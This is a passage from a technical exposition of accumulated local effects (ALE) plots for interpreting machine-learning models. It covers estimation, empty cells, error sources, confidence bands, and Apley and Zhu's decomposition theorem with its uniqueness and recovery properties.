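For the model $f=x_1x_2$ with bin edges for $x_1$ at 0, 0.5 and 1, moving $x_1$ across a bin changes the prediction by $0.5\,x_2$. The cases $(0.2,0.1)$ and $(0.4,0.5)$ fall in the first bin, and their differences are 0.05 and 0.25, which average 0.15. The cases $(0.6,0.7)$ and $(0.9,0.8)$ fall in the second bin, and their differences are 0.35 and 0.40, which average 0.375. The running sum of these averages is 0.15 in the first bin and 0.525 in the second. Subtracting its mean over the four cases, 0.3375, gives centered values of $-0.1875$ and $0.1875$.

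Partial dependence would use all four cases for both steps, so it would rise in a straight line, by $0.5\times0.525=0.2625$ per step. The second ALE step is larger than the first because the cases with a high $x_1$ also have a high $x_2$. The same dependence made the product's main effects curved when the features were normally distributed.

A feature such as color has no natural order, so it has no neighboring values to step between. Apley and Zhu order the levels so that adjacent ones have similar distributions of the other features. Each step then moves a case to a level where similar cases occur. The result depends on this ordering as well as on the model.

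### Two features, and cells without data

For a pair, the bins of the two features form a grid of $K^2$ cells. If a cell runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ in $x_j$ and from $w_{m-1}$ to $w_m$ in $x_l$, each case in it contributes

$$[f(z_k,w_m)-f(z_{k-1},w_m)]-[f(z_k,w_{m-1})-f(z_{k-1},w_{m-1})],$$

with the case's own values for all other features. The estimator averages these numbers within each cell, then adds up the averages of all cells below and to the left, including the cell itself. It then centers this raw effect as in the definition, using the single-feature estimator for the main effects.

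With 100 bins for each of two features, there are 10,000 cells, and if the features are correlated, many of the cells contain no cases. The average in an empty cell is undefined, but the running sum has to include it. Apley and Zhu think some value has to be substituted. Their R package, ALEPlot, uses the average of the nearest non-empty cells, weighted by the number of cases in each. It includes enough cells to cover 10 percent of the data, up to a maximum of ten cells.

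The substitute can be wrong even when $f$ depends on only the two features. An example is $f=x_1^2x_2$, with the same four cases and edges at 0, 0.5 and 1 for both features. The true difference is 0.125 in the two cells on the left and 0.375 in the two on the right. All four cases lie in the lower left and upper right cells, which are equally near the empty upper left cell. The upper left cell can therefore receive 0.375 instead of 0.125, and the raw effect in the upper right cell is then 1.25 instead of 1.

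The wrong value also raises the main effect of $x_2$ in the raw effect by 0.25, so on this small grid, subtracting that main effect removes the error. The final interaction is 0.1875 in the lower left cell and $-0.1875$ in the other three, whatever values go into the empty cells. Apley and Zhu sketch a proof of a similar cancellation on larger grids. If an empty cell lies outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every point, the value substituted there does not affect the estimate inside that region.

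A hole in the middle of the data is different. Keep $f=x_1^2x_2$, but use edges at 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both features, with one case in each corner cell, two in each side cell, and none in the center. The true difference in the center is 3. The four side cells are equally near, and their differences are 1, 3, 3 and 5. If the program picks the cell with 5, every value of the finished interaction moves by 0.5:

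| | $x_1$ from 0 to 1 | $x_1$ from 1 to 2 | $x_1$ from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ from 0 to 1 | 3.83 → 4.33 | 0.83 → 0.33 | −4.17 → −4.67 |
| $x_2$ from 1 to 2 | −0.17 → −0.67 | (empty) | −0.17 → 0.33 |
| $x_2$ from 2 to 3 | −3.67 → −4.17 | −0.67 → −0.17 | 4.33 → 4.83 |

The error is small in the corner cells, but in the side cells, which hold eight of the twelve cases, it is about as large as the interaction itself. It is avoidable here because there are no other features to average over, so four predictions at the corners of the empty cell would give exactly 3. With more features this doesn't work, because we don't know what values the other features would take in a cell without cases.

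ALEPlot can mark empty cells with black rectangles, so readers can at least see which cells have no data. *SAILS*, Heiß and colleagues' method for fitting smooth curves to local effects, doesn't use substitute values. It rebuilds the interaction by integrating those curves along $x_j$ and leaves out the grid points where a curve has no data.

### Tests against known and unknown effects

Apley and Zhu first tested the estimator on the 100-leaf tree whose predictions in the empty corners had distorted the partial dependence curves. The ALE curves from the same tree were close to the true effects, a line and a parabola.

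For the second test, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the response $x_1+x_2^2$. In each of 50 runs, they fitted a neural network with ten hidden nodes to 200 new points. In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 percent of the variance. The noise limits any model to about 97.2 percent, so these fits were about as good as they could be. The ALE curves were close to the truth in all 50 runs, while many of the partial dependence curves were too far off to be useful. Cross-validation did not reveal this problem because it checks a model only where there are data.

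These results are convincing for the case they cover, but that case is favorable. Both tests use the same additive function, and Apley and Zhu plot the results without measuring the errors.

The bicycle data are a harder test, with 11 features, many of them strongly correlated. The neural network explained about 90 percent of the variance in cross-validation. Its ALE curves show rentals peaking at 8 in the morning and again at 5 to 6 in the evening, and falling as wind speed increases. The ALE curve for the "feeling temperature", which takes humidity and wind into account, rises until about 26 °C and then falls, while the partial dependence curve keeps rising beyond 40 °C.

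Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. It is probably the better description, but nobody knows the true effect. The model has actual temperature as a separate feature, which ALE holds fixed while changing the feeling temperature. The effect of a hot day is therefore split between two curves, and common sense is little help in judging either one alone.

### Computing cost

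Estimating the ALE effect of the features in $J$ takes $2^{|J|}\,n$ predictions, because each case is evaluated only at the corners of its own cell. Partial dependence takes $K^{|J|}\,n$ predictions, because every case is evaluated at every grid point. With $K=50$ grid points per feature, partial dependence takes 25 times as many predictions as ALE for a main effect and 625 times as many for a pair.

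In the bicycle example, with $K=100$, an ALE plot for a pair needs about 70,000 predictions, and a partial dependence plot needs 174 million. On Apley and Zhu's laptop, each ALE plot took less than a second, while partial dependence took about 5 seconds for a main effect and 8 minutes for a pair. If one refines the grid as $n$ grows, keeping the number of cases per cell constant, the number of predictions grows in proportion to $n$ for ALE and $n^2$ for partial dependence.

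### Convergence in large samples

Apley and Zhu prove in two steps that the estimator for a main effect is consistent. First, with the bins fixed, the estimate converges to the average changes over those bins as the number of cases grows. Second, with enough bins, these average changes come arbitrarily close to the ALE curve. The two limits can be combined if the number of cases grows fast enough relative to the number of bins, but the theorem does not give the required rate.

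The theorem for pairs has the same form. It also assumes positive density everywhere, so each cell of a fixed grid eventually contains cases as the sample grows. If some combinations never occur, their cells stay empty however large the sample, and the estimate still depends on the substitutes.

Both theorems treat $f$ as given. In practice, people fit $f$ to a sample and often use the same sample to estimate ALE, as Apley and Zhu intended. The estimated curve can then differ from the effect in the data-generating process because of the model, the estimator, or both.

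### Where the error comes from

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate these causes. They divide the mean squared error of a main effect into bias and variance, each with one part from the model and one from the estimator. The estimator is biased if bins are too wide or empty. Given the number of cases in each bin, its variance is

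$$\sum_{k\le k(x_j)}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the prediction differences within bin $k$. If $x_j$ has no interactions in the model, all cases in a bin give the same difference, so $\sigma_k^2$ is zero and a single case per bin is enough. The estimate for an additive model is therefore nearly free of sampling error, which is one reason why Apley and Zhu's simulated tests were favorable.

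Whether more bins increase the variance depends on the model. With equally filled bins, the variance of each bin's average difference is the variance of the differences in that bin multiplied by $1/n_k = K/n$. If $f$ is smooth and the bins are also equally wide, the differences shrink in proportion to $1/K$ and their variances in proportion to $1/K^2$. Each bin then contributes a variance of order $1/(Kn)$, and the total over $K$ bins is of order $1/n$. In a model with jumps, such as a tree, a jump keeps its full size however narrow the bin around it, so its contribution to the variance grows in proportion to $K/n$.

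Their simulations include a case with correlated features and an interaction, which Apley and Zhu's simulations lacked. The true function is $x_1+x_2^2/2+x_1x_2$, the features are normal with a correlation of 0.9, and each sample has 1,250 cases. They fitted a smooth additive model that allows for pair interactions, and XGBoost, which combines many small trees. They compared three ways to estimate the effect: on the training data, on a held-out fifth of the data, and by five-fold cross-validation, averaging the five curves. The table gives the mean squared error for $x_1$ with well-tuned models, relative to the same method applied to the true function.

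| Method and model | Training data | Held-back data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, smooth model | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| ALE, smooth model | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Partial dependence, XGBoost | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| ALE, XGBoost | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

With XGBoost, the error of partial dependence on the training data is 17 times that of ALE. On the held-back data, nearly all of the partial dependence error is bias, which averaging over more cases would not reduce. Partial dependence does not have this problem with the smooth model, presumably because that model extrapolates well to combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ missing from the data. These measurements support Apley and Zhu's diagnosis and show that the error depends on the type of model.

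ALE loses its advantage over partial dependence when the model is jagged and there are few cases. For an XGBoost model that Heiß and colleagues deliberately overfitted, the error for $x_2$ on held-back data was 0.60 with ALE and 0.39 with partial dependence. The held-back set had 250 cases for about 100 bins. The bin edges came from the theoretical distribution, so about 8 percent of the bins would be empty by chance. Apley and Zhu's quantile bins avoid empty bins, but each bin would still contain few cases.

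Users disagree about whether to compute ALE on training data or on new data, and these results also help to settle that question. In the simulations, Heiß and colleagues found that using the training data added negligible bias, even for overfitted models. New data should give less bias in theory, but the larger number of cases in the training data mattered more. They recommend the training data, or cross-validation if the model may be overfitted. They tested only two types of model and a handful of features.

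### How many bins?

ALE avoids extrapolation only if the bins are narrow, because it moves each case to both edges of its bin. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, measure what happens when the bins are wide. Their test function is mild where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are close, as they are in the data, and grows rapidly where they differ by more than 1.2. The values of $x_1$ form five clusters between 0 and 10, and a third feature, which interacts with $x_1$, adds a lot of variation.

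They compare ALE with their own estimator, A2D2E, which uses the same bins but measures the slope closer to each case. It places a small cube around the case, evaluates $f$ at all the corners, and averages the slopes in $x_j$ along the edges. The errors below are root mean squared errors, averaged over 100 samples of 1,000 cases:

| Number of bins | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
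| ALE | 79.97 | 37.96 | 10.03 | 4.64 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| A2D2E | 3.14 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4.75 | 4.99 |

With few bins, ALE moves cases far into the region where the function takes extreme values. With many bins, the two estimators are equally accurate, but both are less accurate than A2D2E with five bins because of the gaps between the clusters. A bin that spans a gap stays wide however many bins there are, but it holds fewer cases as the number of bins grows, so the average slope across the gap becomes less certain.

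Staying close to the observed case improves the estimates, while the shape of the cube contributes little. DALE, an older variant that averages exact derivatives at the observed cases, has almost the same errors, for example 1.62 with five bins. The cube is useful for models without informative derivatives, such as trees, but it has $2^d$ corners. With the 11 features of the bicycle data, it requires 2,048 predictions per case, compared with two for ALE. *RHALE* instead keeps the number of predictions low and adapts the bins, making them wide where the local effects are similar and narrow where they change.

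Chang and Chang also run a test similar to Apley and Zhu's. The function is again $x_1+x_2^2$, with a third feature, $x_3$, that has no effect. Both $x_2$ and $x_3$ equal $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model here predicts by averaging the nearest training cases. There are 300 cases and 40 bins, so each bin has seven or eight cases. The error is 0.122 for ALE and 0.116 for partial dependence, so ALE loses the large advantage it had with the tree and the neural network. Across six additive functions, ALE has the lower error for four under this strong dependence, for three under weaker dependence, and for none when the features are independent.

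Partial dependence and ALE have similar total error for different reasons. In the version with weaker dependence, partial dependence gives the irrelevant feature a clear upward or downward trend in sample after sample. ALE reduces this false trend, but its individual curves vary widely. More data or fewer bins can reduce that variation. A user with only one sample still needs a way to judge how reliable a jagged ALE curve is.

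### Confidence bands

The usual way to measure how much the estimated curves vary is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and repeats the estimate on each. Each new sample has its own quantiles, and therefore its own bins, so the curves are not directly comparable. Several programs solve this by taking the bins from the full data and using them for every sample, as *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2023) describes.

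The larger choice is whether to refit the model to each bootstrap sample. Okoli compares both options using 100 bootstrap samples from a small data set, the average mathematics scores of 160 schools. Most bands are narrow when the model is held fixed, but they become much wider when it is refitted. With refitting, an apparent decline in scores as the share of girls in a school rises is no stronger than a purely random feature could produce.

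In Heiß and colleagues' terms, a band computed with a fixed model covers only the variance of the estimator. Refitting the model adds the model's variance, which can be larger. For one feature in their simulations, with a tuned XGBoost model and 1,250 cases, the model accounted for about two thirds of the total variance of the ALE estimate. Okoli considers refitting mandatory when there are too few data to set some aside for testing, but accepts a fixed model for larger data sets if the model has been properly validated. Using a fixed model is reasonable for studying what that particular model does. For studying the process behind the data, the resulting band is too narrow whenever refitting would noticeably change the model, regardless of sample size.

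Neither kind of band accounts for bias. If a bin is so wide that ALE extrapolates, or the program fills an empty grid cell with the wrong value, the same error recurs in nearly every bootstrap sample, so the band can be narrow even when the curve is wrong.

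## What does Apley and Zhu's decomposition theorem prove, and in what sense is it unique?

A confidence band describes how precisely we have estimated an ALE effect, but not whether that effect was the right thing to estimate. Apley and Zhu address this with their ALE decomposition theorem, which they take to mean that ALE plots estimate the correct quantities "in some sense". The theorem makes three claims:

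- The ALE components $f_J=\mathcal{H}_J(f)$ add up to $f$.
- Decomposing a component again returns that component and nothing else: $\mathcal{H}_J(f_J)=f_J$, and $\mathcal{H}_u(f_J)=0$ for every other subset $u$ of $D$.
- No other set of components that adds up to $f$ behaves this way under the operators $\mathcal{H}_J$.

Apley and Zhu call the behavior under repeated decomposition "orthogonality-like". Iwasawa and Matsumori split it into idempotence ($\mathcal{H}_J\circ\mathcal{H}_J=\mathcal{H}_J$) and operational orthogonality ($\mathcal{H}_u\circ\mathcal{H}_J=0$ for $u\neq J$).

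We can check both on the product $x_1x_2$ of two standard normal features with correlation 0.8. The main effect of $x_1$ is $0.4(x_1^2-1)$. Its slope is $0.8x_1$, and accumulating and centering that slope returns the same function. The interaction is $x_1x_2-0.4(x_1^2+x_2^2)$. Its slope in $x_1$ averages to zero among cases with the same $x_1$, so it has no main effect of $x_1$.

The first version of the paper states the theorem for differentiable functions. The journal version drops that condition because it defines ALE by limits of finite differences. The theorem therefore assumes that these limits exist, both for $f$ and for every intermediate function.

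### How the proof works

Most of the work lies in two facts about the raw effects $\mathcal{L}_J$:

$$\mathcal{L}_u\circ\mathcal{L}_u=\mathcal{L}_u,\qquad \mathcal{L}_u\circ\mathcal{L}_J=0\ \text{ unless } u\subseteq J.$$

For a pair, the first holds because the raw effect is zero along the edges $x_1=a$ and $x_2=b$. Applying $\mathcal{L}_{12}$ subtracts the values on those edges, so it leaves the raw effect unchanged. The second holds because $\mathcal{L}_J$ returns a function of $x_J$ alone. If $u$ contains a feature outside $J$, differencing in that feature gives zero.

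Now take the interaction operator for a pair and apply $\mathcal{L}_1$ to its output:

$$\mathcal{L}_1\circ\mathcal{H}_{12}=\mathcal{L}_1\circ(I-\mathcal{L}_\emptyset)\circ(I-\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2)\circ\mathcal{L}_{12}.$$

A constant has no slope, so $\mathcal{L}_1\circ\mathcal{L}_\emptyset=0$ and the first bracket drops out. The second bracket gives $\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_1\circ\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_1\circ\mathcal{L}_2=\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_1-0=0$, so the interaction has no raw main effect and hence no centered one. Applying $\mathcal{L}_{12}$ instead makes both brackets drop out, which leaves $\mathcal{L}_{12}\circ\mathcal{L}_{12}=\mathcal{L}_{12}$. Applying the remaining steps of $\mathcal{H}_{12}$ then gives $\mathcal{H}_{12}\circ\mathcal{H}_{12}=\mathcal{H}_{12}$. Larger sets work the same way, with more brackets.

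The full set $D$ needs its own argument, because Apley and Zhu define its component as the remainder, $\mathcal{H}_D=I-\sum_{v\subset D}\mathcal{H}_v$. For a smaller set $u$,

$$\mathcal{H}_u\circ\mathcal{H}_D=\mathcal{H}_u-\sum_{v\subset D}\mathcal{H}_u\circ\mathcal{H}_v=\mathcal{H}_u-\mathcal{H}_u=0,$$

and similar lines give $\mathcal{H}_D\circ\mathcal{H}_u=0$ and $\mathcal{H}_D\circ\mathcal{H}_D=\mathcal{H}_D$. Defining $f_D$ as the remainder also makes the components add up to $f$ automatically.

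Uniqueness takes one more line. Suppose $f=\sum_J g_J$, where $\mathcal{H}_J(g_J)=g_J$ and $\mathcal{H}_u(g_J)=0$ for $u\neq J$. Apply $\mathcal{H}_u$ to both sides. Because the operator is linear,

$$\mathcal{H}_u(f)=\sum_J\mathcal{H}_u(g_J)=\mathcal{H}_u(g_u)=g_u,$$

so $g_u$ is the ALE component. Apley and Zhu say themselves that the theorem follows trivially from the definitions and the properties of the operators.

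### What the uniqueness claim rules out

The last step uses only the linearity of the ALE operators, so it also works if any other family of linear operators, one for each subset of $D$, replaces the $\mathcal{H}_J$. At most one decomposition of $f$ can then meet the conditions. If the operators are also idempotent and operationally orthogonal, and their outputs add up to $f$, then exactly one decomposition meets the conditions, and its components are those outputs.

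Fixing features at zero is such a family. It takes $g(0,0)$ as the constant, $g(x_1,0)-g(0,0)$ as the main effect of $x_1$, the corresponding difference for $x_2$, and the rest as the interaction. For $x_1x_2$ it returns only an interaction, $x_1x_2$ itself. That interaction fails the test under ALE's operators because it has an ALE main effect of $0.4(x_1^2-1)$. The ALE interaction also fails the other family's test, because fixing $x_2$ at zero turns it into $-0.4x_1^2$, which counts as a main effect. Each decomposition is therefore unique only with respect to its own operators.

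Even an absurd rule can satisfy the theorem's conditions. We can start from the same family, call the interaction it gives $h$, then add $5h(1,1)\,x_1$ to the interaction and subtract it from the main effect of $x_1$. The product $x_1x_2$ then has a main effect of $-5x_1$ and an interaction of $x_1x_2+5x_1$. The new operators are still linear, and their outputs still add up to the function. Decomposing the new interaction gives the same $h$, so the rule again adds $5x_1$ to the interaction, and the main effect is $5x_1-5x_1=0$. The rule is idempotent and operationally orthogonal, so its decomposition is unique in the theorem's sense.

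Uniqueness is harder to get when the conditions refer only to the components and not to the method's operators. The Hoeffding decomposition, a form of functional ANOVA, is unique under constraints on which components may be correlated. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) weakens those constraints to suit decision trees, and the decomposition is then no longer unique in general. The paper restores uniqueness by also requiring the components to be piecewise constant.

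ALE's conditions can be put in a similar form, at least for smooth functions. The proof for larger sets gives $\mathcal{L}_u\circ\mathcal{H}_u=\mathcal{L}_u$, so if $\mathcal{H}_u(f_J)=0$, then $\mathcal{L}_u(f_J)=0$ as well. An accumulated effect that is zero everywhere has an average local effect of zero everywhere. The theorem's conditions therefore amount to two demands on each component $f_J$ other than the constant. It must have mean zero, and for every non-empty set $u$ smaller than $J$,

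$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial^{|u|}f_J}{\partial x_u}(X)\,\Big|\,X_u=z_u\right]=0\quad\text{for all } z_u.$$

With two features, this means that the interaction's slope in $x_1$ averages to zero at every value of $x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$. We can now see directly why the main effect has to be the ALE one. Differentiate $f=f_\emptyset+f_1+f_2+f_{12}$ with respect to $x_1$ and average over cases with the same $x_1$. The constant and $f_2$ disappear in the differentiation and $f_{12}$ in the averaging, which leaves

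$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(X)\,\Big|\,X_1=x_1\right]=f_1'(x_1).$$

This fixes $f_1$ up to a constant, and the zero mean fixes the constant.

In this form, the uniqueness result is nontrivial. Its requirement that average slopes be zero is the counterpart of the rule in classical functional ANOVA that a component averages to zero over each of its own features. The two rules agree when features are independent, but one has to choose when they are dependent, and the theorem doesn't justify requiring zero average slopes over some other condition. Apley and Zhu justify that choice elsewhere, with reasons such as avoiding extrapolation in main effects.

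### Did Apley and Zhu claim more?

Iwasawa and Matsumori write that the appendix "apparently treats" these properties as unique to ALE, and they argue that every method for isolating interactions should have them. The wording of the theorem does not support their reading of the appendix. In it, Apley and Zhu explicitly define "unique" by the conditions on $\mathcal{H}_J$, and they compare decompositions of one function under fixed operators. The theorem does not cover other families of operators.

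The surrounding discussion could have given that impression. Apley and Zhu compare ALE with functional ANOVA for dependent features, whose components satisfy certain zero correlations, and suggest that ALE's "pseudo-orthogonality" may be more useful for visualizing effects. They do not mention that other methods could share it. But they also grant partial dependence the recovery properties described below, so they probably did not think that all of ALE's good properties were exclusive to it. The word "apparently" is therefore appropriate. Iwasawa and Matsumori construct other methods with the same properties, so their argument does not depend on what Apley and Zhu believed.

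Uniqueness results have caused similar confusion elsewhere in work on model explanations. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide a prediction among the features according to a list of axioms. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, point out that several methods can satisfy axioms meant to define just one, and still contradict each other in practice. They also mention a technical axiom for interactions between players that, according to critics, exists only to make the result unique.

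### Additive recovery

A more useful test is whether a method recovers effects we already know. ALE does this when $f$ is a sum of one-feature functions $g_j(x_j)$, a property called additive recovery. In that case, the local effect of $x_j$ is $g_j'(x_j)$ whatever the values of the other features, so the ALE main effect is $g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$, however strongly the features depend on each other.

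It extends to interactions. Suppose $f$ is a sum of functions $g_J(x_J)$ of at most $k$ features each, and let $J$ be a set of exactly $k$ features. The derivative with respect to all the features in $J$ removes every term that lacks one of them, and the only term that contains them all is $g_J$. Hence $\mathcal{L}_J(f)=\mathcal{L}_J(g_J)$, and

$$f_J=\mathcal{H}_J(g_J)=g_J-\sum_{u\subset J}\mathcal{H}_u(g_J).$$

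The ALE component differs from the correct function only by functions of fewer features. The same argument shows that all components of order above $k$ are zero, so ALE does not produce interactions of a higher order than those in $f$.

Zhu and Apley give a version for pairs that makes a weaker assumption about $f$. If $x_j$ has no interactions involving more than two features, ALE recovers each of its pair interactions up to functions of single features, even if the other features have higher-order interactions with one another.

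The guarantee does not cover effects of order below $k$. For $x_1x_2$, ALE recovers the interaction up to one-feature functions, but it also adds two U-shaped main effects that are not in the formula. These are not errors, because the main effects of a function with interactions depend on the rule used to define them. Additive recovery is not enough to choose among these rules. The absurd rule that gives a main effect of $-5x_1$ also recovers additive functions up to constants, since it changes nothing when $h=0$.

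For a group of features that interact only among themselves, we can say more. Let $f(x)=g(x_J)+h(x_{\setminus J})$. For non-empty subsets $u$ of $J$, the ALE components of $f$ are those of $g$, because $h$ has no local effects in those features. By the theorem, all the components of $g$ add up to $g$, so

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq u\subseteq J}f_u=g(x_J)-\mathbb{E}[g(X_J)].$$

The distribution of the features affects how the total is divided within the group, but it changes the total only by a constant. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact only with each other, the sum of their main effects and their interaction shows their joint effect exactly. If $x_1$ also interacts with $x_3$, part of that interaction can end up in the main effect of $x_1$, and the sum is no longer exact.

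Additive recovery also concerns only the fitted function. When two models fit equally well, we cannot use ALE or partial dependence to determine which is closer to the process that generated the data.

### Multiplicative recovery

Apley and Zhu describe a second kind of recovery, for products. Let $f(x)=g(x_J)\,h(x_{\setminus J})$, and suppose that the features in $J$ are independent of the others. Dependence within each group is allowed. When we differentiate with respect to features in $J$, the factor $h$ stays as it is, and by independence the average of the product is the product of the averages. For every non-empty $u\subseteq J$ this gives

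$$\mathcal{H}_u(f)=\mathbb{E}[h(X_{\setminus J})]\;\mathcal{H}_u(g).$$

The components have the correct shape, multiplied by the average of the other factor.

Because the decomposition is unique, we can find the remaining components by guessing them and checking the guess. For a set made up of $u$ from the first group and $v$ from the second, our guess is the product $\mathcal{H}_u(g)\,\mathcal{H}_v(h)$. These products add up to $g\,h$. Raw effects of a product also factor across independent groups, so decomposing any one of these products returns it for its own set and gives zero for every other set. The guess is therefore right. This explains why, in the earlier example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with an independent $x_3$, each non-zero component was $x_3$ times a component of $x_1x_2$.

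The factor $\mathbb{E}[h]$ can hide an effect. In that example $x_3$ has mean zero, so the pair interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ disappears, although the two features interact whenever $x_3$ is not zero. If $x_3$ had mean 2, the interaction would be twice that of $x_1x_2$, and if it had mean $-2$, the sign would also be reversed. The effect is still in the decomposition, but part of it is in higher-order components, which few people plot.

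Independence between the groups is essential. Take $f=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ has mean 0, $x_2$ has mean 3, and both are normal with variance 1. If they are independent, the main effect of $x_1$ is the straight line $3x_1$. With correlation $\rho$, the average local effect at $x_1$ is $3+\rho x_1$, and the main effect becomes

$$3x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-1),$$

which is no longer a multiple of $x_1$.

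For a product $g(x_J)\,h(x_{\setminus J})$, the partial dependence on $x_J$ is $g(x_J)\,\mathbb{E}[h(X_{\setminus J})]$ even when the features are dependent, because partial dependence averages $h$ over the marginal distribution of $X_{\setminus J}$ for every value of $x_J$. It also recovers additive functions up to a constant. When the formula is known, partial dependence therefore does at least as well as ALE on both tests, and the reason to prefer ALE is that it avoids extrapolation.

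### Are the components orthogonal?

Two functions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. An inner product assigns a number to each pair of functions, as the dot product does for vectors. The usual choice here is $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,g(X)]$, which is the covariance when both functions have mean zero. Apley and Zhu remark that ALE's operators behave like projections onto orthogonal subspaces, but say they have not found an inner product that makes the components orthogonal.

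ALE components need not be orthogonal in the sense of having zero covariance. For example, the ALE main effects of $x_1+x_2$ are $x_1$ and $x_2$, up to constants, so their covariance is non-zero when the features are correlated. In linear algebra terms, the $\mathcal{H}_J$ are then oblique projections, which split a vector along directions that need not be perpendicular. *NObSP* (2026) explicitly uses oblique projections to divide a neural network's output among its inputs when their contributions overlap.

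A suitable inner product always exists, however, and we can write it down:

$$\langle f,g\rangle=\sum_{J\subseteq D}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}_J(f)(X_J)\;\mathcal{H}_J(g)(X_J)\big].$$

The expression is an inner product if the functions are smooth, their components have finite variance, and every combination of feature values has positive density. It is symmetric, and it is linear in each function because the operators are linear. The inner product of $f$ with itself is a sum of mean squares, so it is never negative. It is zero only if every component is zero, in which case their sum, $f$, is also zero. Any two different ALE components, $f_u$ and $f_J$, are orthogonal. The operator for $u$ gives zero on $f_J$, the operator for $J$ gives zero on $f_u$, and all the others give zero on both, so every term in their inner product is zero.

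The construction works for any idempotent and operationally orthogonal family whose outputs add up to the function, including the absurd one. It defines the inner product so that the different components are orthogonal. Multiplying each term of the sum by a different positive number gives another inner product that works equally well. This kind of orthogonality restates the operator properties and adds no evidence in favor of ALE.

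It also says little about variance. Leaving out the constant, the squared length of $f$ is the sum of the variances of its components, which can be far from the variance of $f$. For $x_1x_2$ with correlation 0.8:

| Source | Contribution to the variance of $f$ |
|---|---|
| Main effect of $x_1$ | 0.32 |
| Main effect of $x_2$ | 0.32 |
| Interaction | 0.13 |
| Covariances between the components | 0.87 |
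| Total | 1.64 |

The new inner product leaves out the covariances, which make up more than half of the total. They can be negative. For $x_1+x_2$ with standard normal features, the component variances add up to 2 at any correlation, while the variance of $f$ is 3.8 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.2 at $-0.9$.

For smooth functions there is a more natural inner product, which does not involve $\mathcal{H}_J$. For each set of features, we multiply the average local effects of $f$ and $g$ and take the mean over the data, then add up the results, using the means of $f$ and $g$ for the empty set. An ALE component has a non-zero average local effect only for its own set of features, so different components are again orthogonal. But this inner product measures slopes, which can be large even when a function barely varies. For example, $\sin(100x_1)/100$ has a variance of about 0.00005, yet its mean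 squared slope is about half that of $x_1$.

Zhu and Apley measure the importance of a main effect by its variance. They accept that the component variances do not add up to the variance of $f$, arguing that forcing them to would conflict with additive recovery. For $x_1+x_2$ at a correlation of $-0.9$, additive recovery gives each feature an importance of 1. If the importances had to add up to the variance of $f$, which is 0.2 here, each feature would get 0.1 by symmetry, even though a unit change in either one still changes the prediction by one unit. They consider additive recovery more desirable in most cases but allow that this could depend on the application. The lower values would be right for someone who wants to know how much the predictions vary in the data as they are.

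## Which properties should every decomposition have?

Apley and Zhu present additive recovery, and the way components behave when decomposed again, as advantages of ALE. Iwasawa and Matsumori argue that any method needs properties like these to capture interactions accurately. They list six requirements and call a method that meets all of them an interaction decomposition (ID). Three of the six have direct counterparts in what Apley and Zhu wrote about ALE.

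| | Name | Requirement | In Apley and Zhu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Unbiasedness | The constant is the mean, $\mathcal{H}_\emptyset(g)=\mathbb{E}[g(X)]$, and every other component $\mathcal{H}_J(g)$ has mean zero | Yes, through centering |
| P2 | Relevance | If $\partial g/\partial x_J=0$, then $\mathcal{H}_J(g)=0$ | No |
| P3 | Lean decomposability | If $g$ depends only on $x_J$, then $\sum_{J'\subseteq J}\mathcal{H}_{J'}(g)=g$ | Only for the full set $D$ |
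| P4 | Idempotence | $\mathcal{H}_J\circ\mathcal{H}_J=\mathcal{H}_J$ | Yes |
| P5 | Operational orthogonality | $\mathcal{H}_{J'}\circ\mathcal{H}_J=0$ for $J'\neq J$ | Yes |
| P6 | Consistency with PD | If all features are independent, $\sum_{J'\subseteq J}\mathcal{H}_{J'}(g)(x_J)=\mathbb{E}[g(x_J,X_{\setminus J})]$ | No |

All six are conditions on the operators, so they apply to a method rather than to a single set of components. Iwasawa and Matsumori also assume that the features have bounded ranges and that all functions are bounded.

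A small example is enough to test most of the listed properties. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ equally often and agree in 90 percent of cases. Their correlation is 0.8, and the average of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $0.8x_1$. Every function of these two features has the form $c_0+c_1x_1+c_2x_2+c_3x_1x_2$.

### P1: the average goes into the constant

Under P1, the constant is the average prediction, and every other component averages zero over the data. A positive main effect then means the feature's value raises the prediction relative to the average. A decomposition that fixes features at zero breaks P1. For the function $x_1^2$, it gives a constant of 0 and a main effect of $x_1^2$, which is never negative.

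Iwasawa and Matsumori admit that P1 could be dropped. But we can make any method that meets the other requirements satisfy P1 too, by subtracting each component's mean from that component and using the average prediction as the constant. P1 is best seen as a convention that stops methods from differing only by constants.

### P2 and P3: the right components and no others

P2 concerns functions in which the features in $J$ have no joint effect. The notation $\partial g/\partial x_J=0$ suggests derivatives, which are useless for trees, so Iwasawa and Matsumori define it by differences. For a pair it means that

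$$g(x_1,x_2)-g(a,x_2)-g(x_1,b)+g(a,b)=0$$

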